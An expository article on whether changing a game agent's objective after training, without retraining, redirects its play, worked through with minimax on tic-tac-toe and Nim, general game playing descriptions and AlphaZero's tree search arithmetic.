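# Changing a Game Agent's Objective Without Retraining: What It Shows About Search, Model-Free Policies and Represented Goals

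## The test and the kinds of agent it is applied to

Programs that play board games and video games usually have one objective, to win or to score as high as possible. Many learned to play through training, and it is often unclear where the objective is located in the finished program. One way to find out is to change the objective after training and watch how the program plays.

Suppose two programs play perfect tic-tac-toe, in which players take turns marking squares and win by completing a line of three. The rule then changes so that whoever completes a line loses, which is called the misère version of the game. In the position below, it is X's turn, and the small letters mark the empty squares.

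```
X  X  a
O  O  b
O  c  X
```

Under the ordinary rule, both programs play a, which completes the top row. Under the inverted rule, that move loses immediately. One program now plays c, which leaves O only a and b, and either move completes a line of O's. The other program still plays a, and it will keep completing lines in later games until someone retrains it.

### Two ways of choosing a move

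A position is everything about the state of a game that affects how it can continue. In chess, as Shannon (1950) described in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, this includes where the pieces are, whose turn it is, and whether a king or rook has already moved, since that rules out castling. Each legal move leads to a new position with legal moves of its own, and this branching structure is the game tree. A branch ends when the game ends. A finished game has a numerical terminal reward, typically +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss.

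From the tic-tac-toe position above, the tree has only five finished games.

| Continuation | Who completes a line | Reward to X, ordinary rule | Reward to X, inverted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| X a | X | +1 | -1 |
| X b, O a | O | -1 | +1 |
| X b, O c, X a | X | +1 | -1 |
| X c, O a | O | -1 | +1 |
| X c, O b | O | -1 | +1 |

The program that switched to c works backward through this table, assuming that O always chooses the reply that is worst for X. This gives a, b and c the values +1, -1 and -1 under the ordinary rule, and -1, -1 and +1 under the inverted one. The program uses the same procedure each time, and only the last column of numbers changes. Square b loses under both rules because O's objective is inverted too, so the new values are not the old ones with their signs flipped. A program that chooses moves by working out continuations during play is a search agent.

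Chess allows the same procedure in principle. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position and games of about 40 moves a side, which gives about 10^120 continuations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Practical programs therefore stop the search early and estimate how good the position is at that point. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this combination of search and evaluation functions from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

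Shannon also described a machine that would do no looking ahead at all. It would hold a "dictionary" with the correct move for every possible position, and at its turn it would look the position up. With roughly 10^43 positions nobody could build it. A neural network can do a similar job without storing the entries, by taking in a position and putting out a move. A rule or network of this kind is a policy. (Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook of the field, use the word more broadly, for any way of behaving, including one that runs a search. Here it has the narrower sense.)

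Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, produces such a network by trial and error. The network's weights are the numbers that determine its output for each input, and they start out more or less arbitrary. As the network plays, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make moves followed by high reward more likely. Many methods also train a value function, which estimates the future reward from a position if play continues in a given way. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since a value is only a prediction of reward.

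A model-free agent is trained by reward and acts from a learned policy or learned values of actions, with no built-in step that simulates the future. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the result of such learning as a function of the form "when in state s, take action a". The tic-tac-toe program that kept playing a is model-free.

### The test

The experimenter trains an agent for an objective R, a rule that assigns a number to every finished game, and then freezes its weights. Next, the experimenter replaces R with a different objective R′ wherever the agent has a place for one, and observes whether the agent's behaviour becomes suited to R′. The weights stay frozen throughout, but the agent may compute as much during play as it did before.

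A little notation shows what is at stake. Write θ(R) for the weights that training on R produced, and s for the position. The move of an agent that combines search with trained networks depends on three things:

move = f(s, θ(R), R)

The experimenter can put R′ in the last slot and leave θ(R) alone. (For tic-tac-toe the search needs no weights, so θ drops out.) For a model-free agent with an ordinary policy the formula is shorter:

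move = g(s, θ(R))

R shaped the second agent's weights, but the agent no longer uses R when it chooses an action, and it has no place to insert R′. Its design therefore guarantees that it will carry on as before, which one can predict without running a game. Experiments are informative when the design leaves the answer open, as it does whenever an agent has some components where the objective can be replaced and also some weights that still reflect the old one.

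The test works only if the best moves under R′ differ from those under the original reward. Raising the reward for a win from 1 to 10 would not change any of the tic-tac-toe searcher's moves, because wins would still rank above draws and draws above losses. Inverting the winning rule is the simplest suitable change, but there are many others. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) lists eleven new goals for Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. They include getting the lowest possible score, dying as quickly as possible, and coming closest to 100 points without going over.

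### Where an objective can sit

"The reward was changed" can describe at least five different interventions, depending on which part of the agent held the objective.

The objective is easiest to change in the rule that scores finished games. In the tic-tac-toe searcher, this rule is a line or two of code, and editing it affects every value the program computes afterward. In a two-player game, the edit must also change the search's assumption about the opponent. A search that scored games by the inverted rule but assumed O played by the ordinary one would rate b as a win, because it would predict that O would complete the diagonal.

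A learned value is much harder to edit. A network trained on ordinary games estimates the old reward, and the objective is spread through its weights along with everything else it learned about the game. An experimenter could flip the sign of its output, but this would give the wrong value for b, which changes from -1 to +1 when flipped even though its true value under the new rule is still -1. Evaluations written by hand have the same problem. Shannon's sample formula gives a queen 9 points and a pawn 1, because queens help to win. A chess program that is supposed to lose but uses this formula will protect its queen. When a search relies on such an estimate where it stops early (a leaf evaluation), the new rule governs only the branches that reach the end of a game, and the old objective governs the rest. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines search with trained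 networks in this way.

A bare policy contains no number to edit, so "changing the reward" can only mean changing the number the game sends out when it ends. A network whose training has stopped does not receive that number. For the new number to matter, someone has to restart training, which takes further experience or computation.

Some agents plan with a learned model, a network trained to predict what follows an action, sometimes including the reward. Sutton and Barto give a hypothetical example of a rat in a maze. The rat turns left or right twice and reaches one of four boxes, with rewards of 0, 4, 2 and 3. After enough practice it goes left and then right, for the 4. The experimenter then puts the rat directly in that box, where it finds that the reward has dropped to 1. If the rat relies on a stored policy, or on stored values for each turn, it has to walk the maze again, possibly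 many times, before its choices change. If it plans with a model, it only has to correct the predicted reward for that box. The next time it compares simulated paths, it chooses right twice, for a reward of 3. But planning relies on predicted rewards, so if the experimenter had changed the reward without letting the rat find out, the rat would still have gone left and then right.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the corresponding point about artificial agents with a separate reward model. An agent that consults this model while planning can adapt faster when the model changes, because it can update its value estimates without new interaction with the environment.

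Finally, designers can make the objective an input. They train one network on many objectives and give it a description of the current one alongside the position. They can then change the objective by changing the description, without editing anything inside the agent. This works only as far as the training covered the new objective. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, as of 2016, networks that adapt their outputs to a specified goal still needed substantial training or reconfiguration before they could take on new tasks.

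### Three results that are easy to confuse

After the experimenter swaps the objective, the agent may behave as before, change but play badly, or change and play well. The tic-tac-toe position has a move for each outcome. An agent that plays a is behaving as before. An agent that plays b no longer completes its own line at the first opportunity, but it loses to a correct reply. Only c is good play under the inverted rule.

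A single move proves little, because an agent that picked squares at random would choose c one time in three. Researchers therefore count results over many games, but their choice of measure can hide the difference between an agent that has not changed its objective and one that has but pursues the new objective badly. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) moved AlphaZero-style networks between variants of board games, among them Hex, where a player wins by connecting two sides of the board, and Misère Hex, where a player who does so loses. They scored each transferred network by its win percentage over 300 games against a network trained on the target variant. This is a sensible measure of competence, but a score near 0% would not distinguish a network that still builds connections as fast as it can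 from one that tries to avoid connecting and is bad at it. Telling them apart requires looking at the moves or adding weaker opponents.

Poor play after a change can have different causes. The agent may have adopted the new objective but lack the skill to pursue it, for example because its search still spends its time on moves that were promising under the old one. The change may also have disrupted the agent, as when a network receives an input unlike anything in its training and its output shifts in no particular direction.

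### The claim under examination

The claim is that this test separates agents with a represented goal from agents with only an embodied one. A represented goal is a state inside the agent that stands for the objective and that the agent uses to choose its actions. An embodied goal is visible in the behaviour that training selected, but no separate state stands for it. On this view, the tic-tac-toe searcher represents winning in its scoring rule, while the trained reaction embodies it in the way a key embodies the shape of a lock.

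Psychologists used a version of the test on animals long before anyone applied it to game programs. Sutton and Barto describe a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson in which rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats stopped eating the pellets. When the lever was returned, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start. The lever no longer delivered pellets, so the rats could not learn from new presses that pressing now led to something unpleasant, much as an agent with frozen weights cannot learn from new games.

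In a 1982 follow-up, Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed much less once the pellets had lost their appeal, while those that had made 500 kept pressing, if anything more vigorously. The usual interpretation is that the less-trained rats acted toward a goal and the overtrained ones acted out of habit. Sutton and Barto map this onto the distinction between planning with a model and acting model-free. They also report that not all psychologists accept this interpretation. Donahoe and Burgos, for example, have argued that model-free processes could explain such results. Philosophers similarly disagree about what passing the test shows about a program.

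The term "model-free" describes how designers built an agent and leaves open what the agent learned. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes a model-free agent that solved considerably more puzzles in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, when it had extra time to compute before committing to a strategy. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims to give the first evidence, beyond behaviour alone, that a model-free agent learned to plan. If training can build a search inside a network, it might also build a slot for the objective that no designer put there. The alignment proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* needs such a slot, because it involves finding a trained model's search and pointing it at a new target.

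## Searching a whole game tree under a new winning rule

In a program that searches a whole game tree, the objective is easy to find. The tic-tac-toe program that switched squares used minimax, a procedure for games in which two players alternate and one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the players are A and B, and all rewards are measured from A's side. Minimax starts at the finished games, assigns each its terminal reward, and works backward. A position where A moves gets the highest value among the positions A can move to. A position where B moves gets the lowest value among B's options, because B tries to minimize A's reward. Once every position one move ahead has a value, A plays the move that leads to the highest.

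Written as a program, this takes a few lines:

```
value(position, reward):
    if the game is over:   return reward(position)
    v = [value(p, reward) for every position p one move away]
    if A is to move:       return the largest number in v
    otherwise:             return the smallest number in v
```

The `reward` function defines the winning rule, and the procedure only passes it down the tree until a game is over. An experimenter can supply a different function without changing any other line.

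The same is true when people solve a game by hand. MIT's course notes *Theory of Impartial Games* (2009) have students label each finished position as won or lost for the player whose turn it is, then label the positions one move earlier, and so on back to the start. For the misère version, the notes tell students to "just invert step 1", the labelling of finished positions.

An error in these notes shows how one wrong label can make many others wrong. In a practice game, players take 1, 3 or 4 chips from a pile, and the stated rule is that whoever takes the last chip loses. The printed solution labels the empty pile as if taking the last chip wins. As a result, nine of the fifteen labels for piles of 0 to 14 chips are wrong. For instance, a pile of two is labelled a loss for the player to move, who could win by taking one chip and leaving the opponent the last one.

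### Nim with heaps of one and two

Nim is small enough to search by hand. Players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap. In *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, Bouton (1901) named the game and worked out perfect play. Whoever takes the last object wins in normal play but loses in the misère version, which Bouton thought was more widely known.

Suppose A is to move with one heap of one and one heap of two, written (1,2). A can leave (1,1), (2) or (1). These are all the ways the game can go, apart from mirror images:

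| A leaves | What follows | Who takes the last object | Reward to A, normal play | Reward to A, misère version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | B takes one, A takes the other | A | +1 | -1 |
| (2) | B takes one, A takes the other | A | +1 | -1 |
| (2) | B takes both | B | -1 | +1 |
| (1) | B takes it | B | -1 | +1 |

B has a real choice only at (2). In normal play B takes both objects and wins. In the misère version B takes one and leaves A the other, and wins again. So (2) is worth -1 to A under either rule, while (1,1) and (1) take their values straight from the table:

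| Position | Value to A, normal play | Value to A, misère version | Normal-play value with its sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), B to move | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| (2), B to move | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| (1), B to move | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| (1,2), A to move | +1 | +1 | -1 |

A wins from (1,2) under both rules, but with different moves. A leaves (1,1) in normal play and (1) in misère play. An experimenter who recorded only the program's estimate of the value of (1,2) would see +1 both times and might conclude that changing the rule had no effect.

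### Why flipping the sign is not enough

Negating the stored values from an earlier search doesn't give the correct values under the inverted winning rule, even though inverting the rule negates the reward of every finished game. The last column shows the negated values. At (1,2), they rate the moves to (2) and to (1) equally, although moving to (2) loses. They also mark (1,2) as lost, although the player to move can win by moving to (1).

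Negating the stored value leads to the opposite mistake with two heaps of two. In normal play, B can copy whatever A does at (2,2) on the other heap and take the last object. In the misère version, if A removes a whole heap, B takes one object from the other and leaves A the last. If A removes a single object, B moves from (1,2), which is a winning position for the player to move. A therefore loses from (2,2) under both rules. The stored value is -1, so negating it gives +1 and wrongly marks the position as a win for A.

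The error comes from the maxima and minima used to compute the stored values. For any two numbers, -max(x, y) = min(-x, -y), so negating the stored values has the effect of making A choose its worst moves under the new objective and B choose the best ones for A. A negated value is therefore A's result under the new rule if both players keep playing for the old one. This matches the correct value where the remaining moves are forced, as at (1,1), but can differ wherever a player has a choice.

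In Nim, flipping the sign of the normal-play values gives the wrong misère result for every position that contains a heap of two or more. Bouton calls a set of heaps "safe" if a player who leaves it can force a win, and he showed that the same sets are safe under both rules unless every remaining heap holds a single object. In that case, an even number of heaps is safe to leave in normal play and an odd number in misère play. In the practice game with chips, the sign flip is wrong for only six of the fifteen piles (4, 5, 6, 11, 12 and 13), because the player to move wins from them under both rules.

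For Nim, one could instead keep the old strategy and change only the endgame, as Bouton did, but this method does not carry over to other games. The mathematician Richard Guy once assumed that it would, as Plambeck recounts in *Advances in losing*. His story concerns Dawson's Chess, a game played with pawns on a board three squares deep. Guy and a colleague published the analysis of normal play in 1956, but nobody had a complete analysis of the misère version as of 2005.

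Plambeck is clear that once the finished position has its new label, a search works out who wins from every other position by the same rule as before. But the theory that lets mathematicians avoid searching no longer works. In normal play, any game in which both players have the same moves behaves like a single Nim heap when it forms part of a larger game, so a complicated position reduces to one number. Misère play allows no such reduction in general. *Misere quotients for impartial games* reports that games lasting at most six moves fall into seven kinds under normal play and more than 2^4,171,779 under misère play. The misère versions of two further Nim variants still needed their own paper in 2025, *Misère Greedy Nim and Misère Bounded Greedy Nim*.

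A search can thus still work after a change of objective that invalidates shortcuts derived from earlier searches, such as stored tables, hand-made formulas and learned leaf evaluations. Minimax code also often saves time by no longer examining moves once it finds one worth +1, the value of a win, because no move can score higher. If the new reward runs from 0 to 8, that stopping rule needs editing too.

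### The opponent's aim

Replacing `reward` changes the aims of both players. B always picks the smallest number, so in the search B works against whatever A now pursues. This is correct for misère Nim, because B is playing the misère version too.

Suppose nobody tells B about the change, and B still tries to take the last object. At (2), B takes both, which is what A wants. The negated values that were wrong for (2) and (2,2) become right because B is playing to win under the old rule.

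Minimax assumes that the opponent wants the opposite of what the program wants, and this assumption becomes stranger when the new objective is not an inversion of the winning rule. If a chess program playing White is told to finish with as many of its own pawns as possible, minimax assumes that Black wants White to have few pawns and would give up a queen to capture one. After 1. f3 e5 2. g4, Black can deliver checkmate by moving the queen to h4, which leaves White with all eight pawns and a perfect score. An ordinary opponent would play this move at once, but the Black that minimax assumes never would, because checkmate ends the game before Black has captured anything. A search that is wrong about the opponent's aim may therefore avoid positions in which White would fully achieve its objective.

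The value minimax computes is still a guarantee, even if it wrongly assumes that Black opposes A's goal. If A can secure five pawns against a Black trying to remove them, A can secure at least five against any opponent. The wrong assumption makes A cautious and causes it to miss chances to do better.

Searching again under a new objective also requires specifying what the opponent wants. To model an opponent with a different aim, the program needs two reward functions and has to pass back a pair of numbers from each finished game, one for each player. Each player then picks the move with the highest number for that player. Unlike minimax, this search needs a rule for how B breaks ties, because B may be indifferent between two moves that matter a great deal to A.

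### Programs that receive the rules as text

The designers of a general game playing program do not know which game it will play. *GGP with Advanced Reasoning and Board Knowledge Discovery* (Łańcucki, 2014) describes the task as playing a game from its rules alone, often under severe time limits and with no human help. According to *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (2020), early work in 1968 and 1992 covered only chess-like games. The field took its present form in 2005, when Stanford researchers introduced the Game Description Language (GDL) and an international competition. Programs in that first competition received a game's rules but not its name, so they could not look up a prepared strategy.

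GDL describes a position as a set of facts, such as which mark is in which square, and the rules as logical statements about those facts. A handful of reserved words have fixed meanings. `legal` states which moves a player may make, and `next` states what will be true after them. The relation `terminal` holds in a position where the game is over, and `goal` gives a player's score there, from 0 to 100. For tic-tac-toe, with white playing x and black playing o, the decisive lines are these, where the arrow reads "if":

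```
goal(white, 100) <= line(x)
goal(white, 0)   <= line(o)
goal(black, 100) <= line(o)
goal(black, 0)   <= line(x)
```

Further lines give both players 50 for a draw. *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (2025) defines player p's score in position S as v if `goal(p, v)` follows logically from the rules and the facts that hold in S. The game has ended in S if `terminal` follows in the same way. Neither `goal` nor `terminal` may depend on a player's current move, so a goal has to be readable from the position alone. In Nim, for example, "A took the last object" has to be written as "the table is empty and it is B's turn".

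Swapping 100 and 0 in the four lines above turns the game into misère tic-tac-toe. The board, the legal moves and the `terminal` relation stay the same. A program that reads the edited file and searches the whole tree will play the new game correctly from its first move. The file also specifies the opponent's goal. Editing only white's two lines would create a game in which both players score 100 when black completes a line, and a program that reads both players' goals would treat the game as cooperative.

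Other objectives need more work. If the winner is whoever has the most lines on a full board, the experimenter must also edit `terminal`, because play would otherwise stop at the first line. This edit changes the tree itself as well as the scores at its ends. The new goal must also be reachable. The repair paper's conditions for a well-formed game include "weak winnability", meaning that for each player some sequence of moves leads to a score of 100. If no move can affect whether the goal is met, all moves have equal value, and the experimenter can't tell from the program's choices whether the swap worked.

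Some of these edits are laborious in GDL. The language has no built-in arithmetic, so "maximise my pawns" would first require rules for counting. *Ludii* (2019), which presents a rival system, says that enlarging a tic-tac-toe board from 3×3 to 4×4 requires adding or changing many lines of GDL. The misère edit is short because the file already defines `line`.

Recent systems accept rules in ordinary language. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) have a language model translate a game's rules and some sample play into a Python program, which a conventional search uses to look ahead. In the version that *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the program includes a function, `get_rewards`, that returns each player's payoff at the end of the game. This function serves the same purpose as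 GDL's `goal`, and if the generated rules are correct, the search can start "without additional training". Rewriting the function should redirect the search, but Lehrach and colleagues also have the language model write rough evaluations of unfinished positions to speed the search up, and these would still reflect the old objective until someone regenerated them.

Search greatly improves such systems. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses (2026)*, a search using rules generated by a language model beat the same model choosing its moves directly by 29 games to 1 in Connect Four. Both sides played by the ordinary rules, so the score measures the value of search but does not test retargeting.

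### How far a full search reaches

Tic-tac-toe has about 5,000 positions, which a computer can search instantly. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and try to line up four, is close to the practical limit for such a search. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) computes the outcome from every position that can arise. There are 49 positions after two moves, about 4.6 million after eleven, and more than 38 billion after twenty-three. The paper also counts how many of them are won, drawn, lost or already finished. If completing four in a row lost the game, the totals and the numbers of finished positions would stay the same, but the computer would have to recompute every win, draw and loss.

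That second pass needs no retraining, but it can take a thousand times as much computation at the time of play as the first, because programs save time by skipping branches that cannot affect the result, and how much they can skip depends on the objective. *Monte Carlo Game Solver* (2020) gives an example from Knightthrough, a race to get a knight across the board. On a 5×5 board, a solver settles the ordinary game in seconds. The misère version took 20.4 billion moves and nearly twelve hours, because both players avoid reaching the far side and the games last longer. *A Reverse Hex Solver* (2017) describes a program for Misère Hex, built on the code of an ordinary Hex solver, that handled boards up to 6×6, while *Quixo Is Solved* (2020) reports that ordinary Hex has been solved on boards up to 10×10.

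Checkers is small enough for a computer proof, which showed in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. Chess is far too large, except near the end of a game, when few enough continuations remain for a program to search them all. Before that, chess programs rely on evaluations of unfinished positions. Nobody can prepare such evaluations in advance for a game that a general game player has never seen.

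Many such programs therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations and spends more time on those that have gone well. The plain version plays each sampled game to the end, often with random moves, and scores the result. The objective still enters only through the scores of finished games, so a new goal takes effect at once, but the values are now estimates and play is weaker as a result. Łańcucki noted in 2014 that this method had produced very strong Go programs but nothing comparable in general game playing, where programs had time to gather only simple statistics about each game. He had his program extract useful board patterns from games it played against itself, which brought up to 20% more wins against a plain version of the search. These patterns would have to be extracted again if the goal changed.

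## What AlphaZero-style search keeps of its old objective

AlphaZero also uses Monte Carlo tree search, but when a sampled continuation leaves the part of the tree built so far, it uses a neural network to estimate the outcome instead of playing the game to the end. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy prior) and a single number v (the value). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate copy for each of chess, shogi and Go. Changing the winning rule after training does not change this network.

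### One simulation

AlphaZero runs many simulations before each move, 800 during training. Each simulation starts at the current position and goes down the tree in four steps.

The first step is selection. At every position s that is already in the tree, the search takes the move a with the highest score under the PUCT formula (short for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds for trees"):

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

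N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from s, and N(s) is the sum of these counts over all moves from s. Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that took a. P(s, a) is the network's prior for a, and the constant c sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks each time the search visits the move. Because N(s) keeps growing, the score of a rarely visited move slowly rises relative to the others.

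*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the full formula, in which c starts at 1.25 and grows logarithmically with the number of visits. The growth is negligible until the number of visits approaches 19,652, so *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) treats c as a constant for smaller searches.

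Selection ends when the search takes a move for the first time. The search then adds the resulting position to the tree (expansion), so a simulation adds at most one position. In leaf evaluation, the network supplies v for the new position and priors for its moves, unless the game has ended, in which case the search uses the result given by the rules and ignores the network's estimate. In the backup step, the search includes the resulting value in the average of every move on the path, switching the sign at alternate positions because the players want opposite results.

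After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. (In training it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, for variety.)

### Three places where the objective enters

| Component | Origin | After the winning rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a finished game | The rules | Follows the new rule |
| Leaf evaluation v | Training on results under the old rule | Estimates the old result |
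| Policy prior P | Training on earlier searches | Favours moves that were good under the old rule |

Only the first row contains something to replace. The objective is in the other two because of how AlphaZero trains. The program plays both sides of every game, and each game ends with a terminal reward z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity for each position in the game:

loss = (z - v)² - Σ π(a) × log P(a) + a small penalty on large weights

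Here π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and the sum runs over all moves. The first term pulls v toward the result of the game, so the value output learns the old objective directly.

The second term trains the prior to match the search's visit distribution. It does not contain z, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that this target is available as soon as the search finishes, long before the game ends. The prior therefore learns the objective indirectly. The search gave most visits to moves with high average values, which came from finished games and from v. Early in training, v is close to noise, so finished games are the only source of information about what wins. As training continues, this information spreads back from the last moves of the game toward the opening. For chess, this took 44 million games,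 all scored by the ordinary rule.

### An example with 800 simulations

Take a position with two legal moves. A was good under the old rule and B was bad, so the network gives A a prior of 0.95 and B a prior of 0.05. It evaluates the position after A at +0.8 and the one after B at -0.8, and later simulations through A also average +0.8. Let c be 1.25 and let an unvisited move count as 0. Both scores are 0 at the start, so assume that the search begins with A. As long as all N simulations so far have gone through A, the scores are:

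score(A) = 0.8 + 1.1875 × √N / (1 + N)

score(B) = 0.0625 × √N

After 199 simulations, A still leads B, 0.884 to 0.882. After 200, B is ahead by a few ten-thousandths, and the search tries it for the first time.

If the game continues after B, the network returns its old estimate of -0.8. B's score falls to -0.8 + 0.03125 × √N, which does not overtake A's again until N reaches 2,697. A search of 800 simulations ends with 799 visits to A and one to B. (Letting c grow, as Schrittwieser and colleagues do, brings the second visit forward to about 2,290.)

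Suppose instead that B immediately ends the game in a win under the new rule. The visit returns +1. B's score then stays above 1, while A's reaches only 0.97 by the end of the search, so B gets all 600 remaining visits and AlphaZero plays it.

The win has to come immediately, because the first visit adds only the position right after B. If B forces a win one move later, after the opponent's reply, the first visit still returns -0.8 and the search ends before it visits B again.

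The search can find an immediate win too late to play it. If the winning move B has a prior of 0.03, it gets its first visit after 518 simulations and then all of the remaining 282, but AlphaZero still plays A because A has more visits. If B's prior is below about 0.024, the search never tries it. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) describes both problems for ordinary play. A promising move may need many more simulations after its discovery before the visit counts reflect it, and some moves get no visits unless the search runs many simulations. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, the average prior is 0.033, and a network that strongly favours a few moves leaves much less for the rest.

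Accounts of AlphaZero disagree on the value it gives an unvisited move. The *Alphazero Primer* from Lc0, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, gives it as 0, the value of a draw. Lc0's release notes (2018) give DeepMind's setting as -1, the value of a loss. A member of the AlphaZero team confirmed in a forum thread, *Alphazero news*, that unvisited moves count as losses, and added that values inside the search run from 0 to 1. On that scale, A is worth 0.9, B 0.1 and an unvisited move 0. With c fixed at 1.25, B gets two of 800 visits, the first after 244 simulations and the second after 730.

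### Why the ending changes before the opening

In a misère version of chess, a player who delivers checkmate loses. If AlphaZero plays this version without retraining, hardly any of its simulations in the opening reach the end of a game, so the search relies almost entirely on the network's outputs. AlphaZero therefore plays the same openings as before, developing its pieces and attacking the enemy king.

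AlphaZero's play changes abruptly near the end of the game. Suppose it can give checkmate with a move whose prior is 0.95. The first simulation tries this move and gets -1 from the rules. The move's score drops to -0.41, so the second simulation tries a different move. If the network rates the position after another move at +0.8, because the attack is still strong, the mating move ends up with 18 of 800 visits and AlphaZero doesn't play it.

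With the old prior, the search is thus quicker to find moves that now lose, since these are often the moves that used to win, and slower to find moves that now win. But the alternatives to checkmate also have high values because they were good under the old rule. One would expect such a program to pursue the opposing king throughout the game but avoid giving mate, without working toward a win, until a draw rule ended the game.

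The more simulations reach finished games, the further from the end of the game the new rule affects play. AlphaZero averages the evaluations below a move, so a few results scored under the new rule hardly change an average that includes hundreds of the network's old estimates. Silver and colleagues present averaging as a strength, because the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree. After the objective changes, the errors no longer cancel, because many of them favor the old rule. AlphaZero could therefore appear to have adopted the new objective if an experimenter looked only at its final moves, or to be unaffected if they looked only at its openings.

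### Repairs and what they cost

The following table shows how some repairs affect the example when c is fixed at 1.25 and B does not end the game.

| Setting | Simulations before B's first visit | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 200 | 1 of 800 |
| Uniform prior (0.5 for each move) | 3 | 10 of 800 |
| Ten times the search budget | 200 | 3 of 8,000 |
| Corrected leaf values (-0.8 for A, +0.8 for B) | 1 | 780 of 800 |

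**A uniform prior** takes one line of code. The search tries B almost at once but rarely returns to it, because the old value network still rates it at -0.8. The change also discards everything the learned prior contained, including which moves are pointless under either rule. The search then spreads its simulations over all legal moves and cannot look as far ahead.

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, tested a similar repair on a different kind of change. They trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8×8 maze with a gap in each of its two walls, then moved the gaps. The goal square stayed the same, so the objective didn't change, but the network's values and priors were now wrong. Searching without the prior helped in some of the altered mazes. When both gaps had switched sides, which made the old route useless, the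 agents still failed, even with relatively large search budgets.

Replacing the value network with **random playouts**, as in plain Monte Carlo tree search, removes the old objective from the leaf evaluations. It also weakens the effect of the old prior. If random games gave A an average of -0.2, B would get its first visit after eight simulations, even with a prior of 0.05.

AlphaZero would lose much of the skill that made it worth retargeting if it used playouts instead of its network's evaluations. Silver and colleagues note that chess programs using traditional Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than conventional engines. Each playout also takes many moves, while the network needs only a single evaluation.

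**A larger search budget** leaves the program alone and costs only computation. It works well against the prior. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* shows that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the distribution y over moves that maximizes

Σ Q(a) × y(a) - λ × KL(P, y)

KL(P, y) measures how far y departs from the prior P, and λ sets the penalty for that departure. (*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) uses the same description to propose a faster search.) Since λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, the prior matters less as the search continues. In the example, λ is about 0.04 after 800 simulations, while the values of A and B differ by 1.6.

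The values are the larger problem, and more simulations correct them only when the search reaches finished games. In chess, AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 positions per second on DeepMind's hardware, so a one-minute search allows about 4.8 million simulations. If every visit to B kept returning -0.8, B would get about 85 of those simulations with c fixed, or about 460 with c growing. That many visits is enough to find a short forced win, but not to replace the network's evaluations in an opening.

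Even with a uniform prior and true rewards, a large search budget may also not be enough. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, constructed a task in which an agent can leave a path at each step. The reward for leaving shrinks the further the agent has gone, but following the path to its end gives the largest reward. For a path of 20 steps, their formula gives a minimum of 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77, before AlphaZero's search reaches the end. (The paper prints 2^2048 for this case, which does not follow from the formula.) The whole tree has only about a million branches, so an exhaustive search could check them all. The bound assumes that AlphaZero's search keeps revisiting finished branches, and real games are rarely this extreme, but a change of objective can cause a mild form of the same problem when the path to a new win runs through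 positions that look worse and worse.

Negating the value takes almost no effort. In the example, it gives A a value of -0.8 and B a value of +0.8, and B gets 780 visits despite its low prior. But the sign flip fails here for the same reason as in Nim, because the negated value is the result, scored under the new rule, of play that aims to win under the old rule.

A chess ending with a king and queen against a bare king shows the error. Under the ordinary rule, the side with the queen wins, so its negated value is close to -1. In the misère version, that side can avoid giving mate and a bare king cannot give it, so the correct value is 0. The program would therefore try to avoid safe positions. For objectives that don't invert the old one, such as keeping as many pawns as possible, a negated value has no useful meaning.

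A more detailed value output allows finer edits to the objective. Since 2019, Lc0's network has predicted separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss (Lc0, 2023). If these are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the ordinary value is 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2. An experimenter who wanted draws to count as losses could compute 0.3 - 0.6 - 0.1 = -0.4 from the same output, without retraining. But the chances would still describe games between players who are content with a draw, so they would reflect fewer risks than a player who needs to win would take.

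**Retraining the value output alone** can make its values correct for the new rule. The example suggests that this would be most of the change needed, since the old prior delays B by only one simulation once the values are right. The delay would be longer with many legal moves and small priors.

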